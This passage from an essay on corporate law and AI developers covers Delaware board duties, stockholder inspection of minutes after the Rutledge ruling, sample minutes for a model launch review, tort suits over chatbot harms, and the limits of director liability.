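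The Delaware Supreme Court upheld Sections 1 and 3 of the bill in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). According to Reed Smith, the two questions before the court were whether the bill could protect certain conflicted deals from challenge and whether it could apply to past events. Neither question concerned the narrower list of records. That list is in force, but the ruling gives no guidance on how courts should interpret it.

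The protections in *Rutledge* do not cover an ordinary model launch, because they concern transactions in which an insider has a conflict. Skadden (2026) says that in those transactions they shield directors, officers and controlling stockholders from both damages and court orders if the company follows the required steps.

If a board lets the chief executive approve releases, stockholders may have less to inspect as well as less to challenge. When the board votes on a launch, its packet is clearly on the list of records they can inspect. When the chief executive approves the launch and then sends the directors the same slides for information, the company can argue that the directors took no action, so the slides are not on the list.

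### What a good minute looks like

Since stockholders will usually see little besides minutes and board materials, the wording of a minute can decide whether a case survives. Here is an inadequate one for the sample release:

> Management presented the safety results for the new model. Discussion followed. The board approved the launch.

Nobody reading this could tell whether the directors knew about the objections. A stockholder would ask the court to infer that the board never discussed the objections, and the directors would have to rely on their memories, as Disney's directors did nine years after the events.

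An adequate minute might read:

> The directors received the risk report and both written objections four days before the meeting. The virologist told them, without management present, that her method had worked in two of five attempts on an earlier version. When a director asked whether anyone had tried it on the final version, the head of safety said no. The board postponed the vote for two days. It told management to run at least 50 attempts, using requests chosen by the virologist, and to send every director the results and her comments.

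This minute is only about 70 words longer, and it shows what the directors had, what they asked and what changed as a result. The company should keep it with the version of the packet the directors received, because the minute proves little if nobody can find the two objections.

Good minutes can also hurt directors. Suppose the method works in six of the 50 attempts and the board launches the model anyway. The minute proves that the directors knew the result, which is most of what a stockholder needs for a claim of bad faith if the launch also broke the law. With the first minute, the stockholder would have had to guess what the directors knew. Lawyers who advise boards to write less are therefore responding to a real danger.

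The amended section 220 weakens the case for that advice. A company with full formal records can usually keep a stockholder away from its emails, but if it has no minutes, the court may order it to produce the emails instead. Emails are generally worse for directors, because people write them in a hurry and leave out the reasons. The advice also mainly helps directors who plan to ignore a warning. Directors whose reasons for launching would look terrible in the minutes should probably reconsider the launch.

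### People injured by a model

People injured by a model cannot sue the directors for breaching their duty of care. They usually sue under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI faces multiple wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Plaintiffs in such cases have to show that the company is legally responsible for the injury, but they do not have to prove anything about the board. Showing that the company is responsible can be hard when a user's own actions come between the model and the harm.

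As a narrow exception to the rule about who can sue directors, creditors of an insolvent Delaware company can bring derivative claims on its behalf. These creditors include injured people who have won judgments against the company. They would be enforcing the company's rights rather than their own, and exculpation would still protect the directors, so these claims would be a poor substitute for compensation after a catastrophe.

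### Does the duty have any force?

Directors almost never pay damages for breaching the duty of care. Even Trans Union's directors paid little themselves. Their case settled for $23.5 million, of which insurers paid about $10 million and the buyer covered nearly all the rest. The law has also been moving in directors' favour. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, interprets *Rutledge* and other recent rulings as part of an effort to protect Delaware's pro-business reputation while companies threaten to leave.

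Stockholders unhappy with a board can usually try to vote it out instead, but at Anthropic the trust and the founders control the elections.

The strongest argument for the duty is that it influences directors long before a judgment. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) argues that corporate governance already regulates AI. His main example is Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman, in which both men used arguments about charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control to fight over how to build a powerful technology. A jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, so the suit does not show that such cases succeed, but it did produce sworn testimony about what OpenAI's directors knew, which no regulator had obtained.

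Settlements can also change how a company is governed, though mostly in oversight cases. Boeing's settlement required it to add a director with safety experience, which may have helped passengers more than the money its insurers paid. Insurers could apply pressure earlier if they asked how a board reviews releases before renewing its policy. They have less reason to ask about care than about oversight, because exculpation makes care claims cheap to insure.

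Reputation probably matters more to most directors than either. Disney's directors won on every claim, but lawyers still read about their sloppy process two decades later. A former central banker or drug company executive on an AI developer's board has little need of the fee, and a court opinion like that could do their reputation considerable damage. Many directors also want to do the job properly, and for them the cases are a useful description of the job even if no stockholder ever sues.

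None of these pressures is reliable. A director's reputation suffers only if people find out what happened, and a conscientious director can still be outvoted. A special board committed to a mission will not necessarily do better. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) examine Ben & Jerry's experiment with guardians who could override its investors, and conclude that it harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the mission. They think the risk of a similar failure can explain why Anthropic lets a large enough majority of investors remove its trust. One ice cream company is limited evidence, but its experience is a reason not to assume that independence from investors produces good decisions.

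A public benefit charter is more binding than a slogan. Ortutay of the Associated Press notes that Google featured "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where the words had no legal force. Anthropic's charter states its purpose, but only stockholders can enforce it, and those who invested for profit have little reason to sue over a release that made money.

Regulation and tort law must provide most of the public's protection, mainly because the duty of care protects a company's owners. Owners can lose no more than their investment, while a dangerous model could injure people who have no stake in the company. Tort law makes the company pay for harm to outsiders, which gives even an indifferent board a reason to ask about such harm. It works best when the victim can be identified and the defendant can afford to pay. After an engineered epidemic, the cause might be untraceable and the company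 might not have enough money to compensate the victims, so the worst dangers require rules that apply before a model is released.

Regulation and the duty of care also support each other. If a statute required a developer to give its directors the outside evaluator's full report at least five days before a launch, a board that approved the launch without it would have let the company break the law. If the directors knew about the rule, a stockholder could then argue that they had acted in bad faith, which an exculpation clause does not cover.
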